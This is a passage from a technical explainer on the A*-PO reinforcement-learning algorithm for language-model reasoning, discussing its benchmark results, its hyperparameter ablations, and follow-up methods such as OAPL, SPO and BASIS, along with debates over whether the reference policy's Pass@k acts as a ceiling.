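Memorization is less of a concern on some of the tests. Qwen2.5-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva Math problems from memory, and A*-PO raised its accuracy on them from 22.4% to 34.6%. REBEL did equally well, while GRPO reached 33.5% and PPO 30.9%. AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT took place after DeepSeek released the starting model for the long-context experiment. On these two, A*-PO raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 20.2%, compared with 19.6% for PPO and 19.1% for GRPO. So at least part of the improvement seems to come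 from real learning. Besides uncontaminated benchmarks, Wu, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing several model families, which the A*-PO experiments did not do.

### Is a smaller KL divergence a benefit?

A*-PO stayed closest to the reference policy at every model size on MATH. At 7B, its KL divergence from that policy was less than half of GRPO's. Brantley and colleagues consider this closeness a benefit and attribute it to the regression against a fixed reference policy.

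The settings may explain part of the difference. A*-PO's β2 of 0.001 acts as a KL penalty ten times as strong as the 0.0001 that PPO and GRPO used. GRPO also made twice as many updates, so it had more chances to move away from the reference policy. A comparison with equal penalties would show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm itself.

A lower KL divergence could be useful if it means the model keeps more of its other abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection, with a correlation of 0.52, and cases where a larger divergence didn't come with more forgetting. Brantley and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their experiments don't show whether A*-PO preserves abilities that the other methods lose.

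### What happened when the settings changed

Brantley and colleagues varied N, the number of reference answers per problem, from 1 to 32 while training the 3B model on MATH. Training reward rose almost steadily with N, but accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about N = 8, the value used in the main experiments.

With N = 8, removing the problems that the reference policy never solved in stage 1 cut stage 2 training time by 28% and gave the highest MATH500 score of all the filtered and unfiltered runs. The main results don't include this saving. GRPO or PPO could use the same filter, but they would first need to sample answers from the reference policy, which A*-PO already does in stage 1.

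The last test varied β1. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy both improved as β1 fell from ∞ to 1/8. At ∞, V̂ is the reference policy's average reward. The main experiments used 1/2, so they may slightly understate A*-PO's performance. Brantley and colleagues suggest that even smaller values could set a target too high for the model to reach.

Lower values of β1 also gave a higher loss at the start of training and a lower one at the end. The view of V̂ as a baseline explains why. Ignoring the small log-ratio term, the average loss on a problem is

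p(1 − p) + (p − V̂)²,

where p is the model's current success rate. The second term is smallest when V̂ matches that rate. Take the earlier example of a problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time. With β1 = ∞, V̂ is about 0.25, and the loss rises from 0.19 to 0.44 as the success rate climbs to 75%. With β1 = 1/8, V̂ is about 0.83, and the loss falls from 0.52 to 0.19. The more optimistic baseline fits badly at first but suits the model that training produces.

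## How has A*-PO been used, changed and questioned since 2025?

The most direct successor to A*-PO is OAPL, which keeps the V* estimator and squared loss but drops the fixed reference policy. Ritter, Oertell and four colleagues, including Brantley and Sun, introduced it in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026).

### OAPL and the moving reference

OAPL addresses a mismatch in large training systems, which usually generate answers with an inference engine and update the weights with a separate trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same answer because they implement the calculations differently. The engine also often runs with weights that are a few updates old, to avoid waiting. Its answers are therefore off-policy. GRPO systems often correct for this by importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by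 the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. These ratios add noise and become unreliable when the models differ a lot.

OAPL instead treats the engine's copy of the model as the reference policy. The copy generates several answers to each problem, and OAPL uses the same answers both to estimate V* and to train the model. After a set number of updates, the trainer sends its new weights to the engine, discards the old answers and starts again with the new copy as the reference, so the model is not kept close to its original starting point.

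OAPL drops A*-PO's separate first stage and trains on a group of answers per problem instead of one. As in GRPO, every advantage is zero if all the answers in a group earn the same reward. But OAPL also trains on the answers it uses to estimate V*, while A*-PO uses its eight reference answers only to compute V̂.

Ritter and colleagues first tested OAPL on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They compared it with GRPO with importance sampling, which trained on answers at most one iteration old. OAPL refreshed its reference every 50 updates. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher on the 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competitions, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. These scores average the best result of each run, which probably overstates both methods' performance. GRPO's answers also became much less varied during training, while OAPL's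 did not. OAPL still learned stably when it refreshed its reference only every 100 updates.

The two methods differ in their loss, their KL penalty and how often they refresh the engine, so the experiment doesn't show how much V* contributes. A comparison with AGRO, which has a similar loss but a group-average baseline, would help separate these effects.

In the second test, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a public 14-billion-parameter coding model trained with a modified GRPO. Starting from the same DeepSeek model, they generated eight answers to every problem in DeepCoder's training set and dropped the problems for which none of the eight was correct. They trained on the rest for one pass without refreshing the reference, so the last updates used answers from a model about 400 updates old. They then generated new answers to 4,000 problems and trained for four more passes.

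On 279 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. Its training used about 200,000 generated answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early answers count as half. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, and they point to others who had the same difficulty. They compared the best of four checkpoints of their own model with the lower score they measured for DeepCoder. The evidence for equal accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence for needing fewer generated answers.

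### A search agent trained with OAPL

Databricks, where three of OAPL's authors work, used the algorithm to train an agent that answers questions by searching document collections. According to its technical report, *KARL* (2026), the company started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model wrote its own training questions from the documents and attempted each one eight times. Databricks removed the questions the model had answered correctly every time or never, trained on the rest, and then repeated these steps with the improved model as the new reference.

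Two rounds raised the average score on six search tasks from 52.6 to 58.9. Most of the gain came from the two tasks used for training, where the average rose from 55.4 to 69.4. On the other four, it rose from 51.2 to 53.7. When the agent combined ten parallel attempts into one answer, its average across all six tasks reached 67.5, matching Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest other model in the comparison.

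These results show that the squared loss can train a large agent on old data. The training experiments compared OAPL with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate specialist models, so they don't show that OAPL trains such an agent better than GRPO does.

KARL also departs from the theory behind the loss. Long searches exceed the model's context limit, so the agent sometimes replaces its history with a summary. Training splits such a search into segments and gives each segment the final reward and the V̂ of the original question. The exact optimal advantage would use the value at the point where each segment begins, which may be much higher or lower than V̂, depending on how the search has gone so far.

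### Uptake by others

By June 2026, Hugging Face had added an experimental A*-PO trainer to TRL, its library for training language models. The documentation page, *A2PO*, describes the original two-stage algorithm for 0-or-1 rewards and gives an example with the published settings. The trainer makes independent tests easier, but the known direct comparisons of A*-PO with other algorithms come from Brantley and colleagues.

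### Should the value stay fixed?

Two other groups also use a single answer per problem but let the baseline change during training. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) object that A*-PO's value estimate doesn't adapt as the model improves, and that its KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference model. The KL penalty is very weak at the published β2, but an outdated baseline does make updates noisier.

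Their method, SPO, keeps a running estimate of the current model's success rate on each problem. Each new attempt updates the estimate, and SPO discounts older results faster the more the model has changed since its last attempt at that problem. With Qwen3-8B, SPO averaged 3.4 points higher than GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. A method can therefore avoid both a critic and groups of answers without using a fixed value.

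BASIS stays closer to A*-PO. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, also sample answers from the reference policy before training. But they use them to estimate the success rate of π*, instead of V*, which also subtracts the KL penalty. If the reference policy gets a share p̂ of its answers right, the estimate is

p̂ · exp(1/β) / (1 − p̂ + p̂ · exp(1/β)).

This estimate is close to p̂ when β is large and approaches 1 as β falls. BASIS can therefore follow the model's progress by changing β, without sampling from the reference policy again. At each step it picks the β whose baselines best fit the rewards in the current batch. In the experiments, β started near 5 and settled at about 0.4 after about 80 steps. For a problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, this change raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.80. A*-PO with β1 = 1/2 would use an estimate of about 0.48 throughout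 training.

BASIS then corrects the estimates using the whole batch. If the model does better than estimated on the other problems in the batch, BASIS raises a problem's baseline in proportion, and if the model does worse, BASIS lowers the baseline. In a test on a partly trained model, these baselines had a lower mean squared error than GRPO's averages of eight answers.

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with these baselines in three update rules: GRPO; GPG, which drops importance weighting; and GSPO, which weights whole answers instead of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with training hours in brackets. REINFORCE++ uses one answer per problem and subtracts the batch's average reward.

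| Update rule | Eight answers per problem | REINFORCE++ baseline | BASIS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% (15.5) | 43.1% (17.7) | 47.3% (8.3) |
| GPG | 49.2% (14.0) | 46.3% (12.9) | 48.3% (6.4) |
| GSPO | 50.2% (14.4) | 49.5% (13.0) | 48.1% (7.2) |

With one answer per problem and no baseline, GRPO reached only 19.2% accuracy and GPG 22.7%, although GSPO still reached 45.8%. A good baseline can therefore matter a great deal in the single-answer setting.

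BASIS halved the training time because it trained for 150 steps and the other methods for 300. Over 300 steps, it took between 12.7 and 16.6 hours, about as long as the rest. These times exclude the first stage, in which the reference policy generated 64 answers to each of 17,398 problems, or about 1.1 million answers, compared with 76,800 during training. Gong and colleagues say this stage took "a few hours" on the same hardware, and they estimate its overhead at well below 5% because many experiments shared it. Someone training a single model would have to add the stage's full time to that model's training time.

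BASIS suggests that A*-PO's reference answers remain useful throughout training, but that no single number computed from them stays useful. It also suggests that eight answers give only a rough estimate, because increasing the number from 8 to 64 cut the error of BASIS's baselines by more than half. However, BASIS doesn't use A*-PO's squared loss, and better baselines don't always produce better models, since A*-PO's MATH500 accuracy levelled off at about eight answers.

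### Why two values of β may help with old answers

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, offer an explanation for the mismatch between β1 and β2. They ask which policy the squared loss favours when all the answers come from an older model. Let ρ be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. At the solution,

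ln ρ + τρ = A/β2,

where A is the advantage and τ is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the baseline equals V* for β2, τ is zero and the solution is π*. A lower baseline makes τ positive, which damps the largest increases and keeps the model from putting too much probability on a few successful answers. A higher baseline makes τ negative. The increases then exceed those of π*, and small errors in the advantage can have large effects.

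Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL with a single β tends towards this last case. Each answer's reward is also used to compute its group's V̂, so V̂ acts, on average, like a baseline that is too high. Choosing β1 much larger than β2 lowers V̂ and makes the solution cautious again. The proof applies less directly to A*-PO, which computes V̂ from separate answers and trains mostly on fresh ones.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B, the single-β version became unstable when β was small or when the answers were 128 or 256 updates old. A simpler baseline, the group's average reward minus β, remained stable. These failures support using two βs. They are weaker evidence against the version of OAPL run by Ritter and colleagues, who used two βs and reported stable training with older answers.

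Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for refreshing the reference policy. They construct a case in which REINFORCE takes exponentially many steps to succeed, even though the starting model often finds the best answer. Average reward rises at first, but the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, leaving little signal to learn from. Repeatedly resetting the reference prevents this, while a KL penalty towards the starting model does not. With resets, a strong penalty can keep each stage easy to optimize while the model still moves far from where it started over many stages.

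On fresh answers, A*-PO's average update is the same as that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, so the warning applies to it in principle. But the constructed case has only one prompt. With a 0-or-1 reward, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of a correct answer, so the two can't move in opposite directions. In A*-PO's usual setting, the problem could arise only if progress on some problems made the model worse at others.

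### Is the reference policy's Pass@k a ceiling?

In the TRL documentation, Hugging Face makes the stronger claim that A*-PO "cannot exceed the reference policy's Pass@K", because V* comes entirely from samples of the fixed reference policy.

This is true only in the narrow sense that π* can't give an answer the reference policy would never give, because it rescales the reference policy's probabilities. But language models assign some probability to almost any answer, and π* can have a much higher Pass@k than the reference policy for the same k. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At β = 1/2, π* solves the problem 6.9% of the time and has a 44% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

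V̂ doesn't impose a ceiling either. If all eight reference answers to a problem are wrong, V̂ is 0, and a correct answer during training then earns an advantage of +1, the largest possible. At a 5% success rate, the model has a 72% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 25 passes, even if it doesn't improve. The optional filter removes this chance, although the model may still get better at the problem by training on others.

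If the claim compares the two models at the same k, the published results also contradict it. In Brantley and colleagues' long-context experiment, A*-PO training raised the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 51 to 61.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on those they could already solve. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view, reporting that RL doesn't improve Pass@k when k is large. Ritter and colleagues, however, found that OAPL improved average Pass@k over the starting model for every k they tested, from 1 to 256. On the November 2025 HMMT, the gap widened as k grew. GRPO also improved on the starting model across a wide range of k, so these gains don't depend on V* or on OAPL's way of refreshing the reference.

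*KARL* reports a similar result for search. Of the questions that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 38% at least once in 16 attempts, even though Databricks had removed such questions from the training data. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because a model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Giving the starting model another 16 attempts would show how many of the questions it could already solve.
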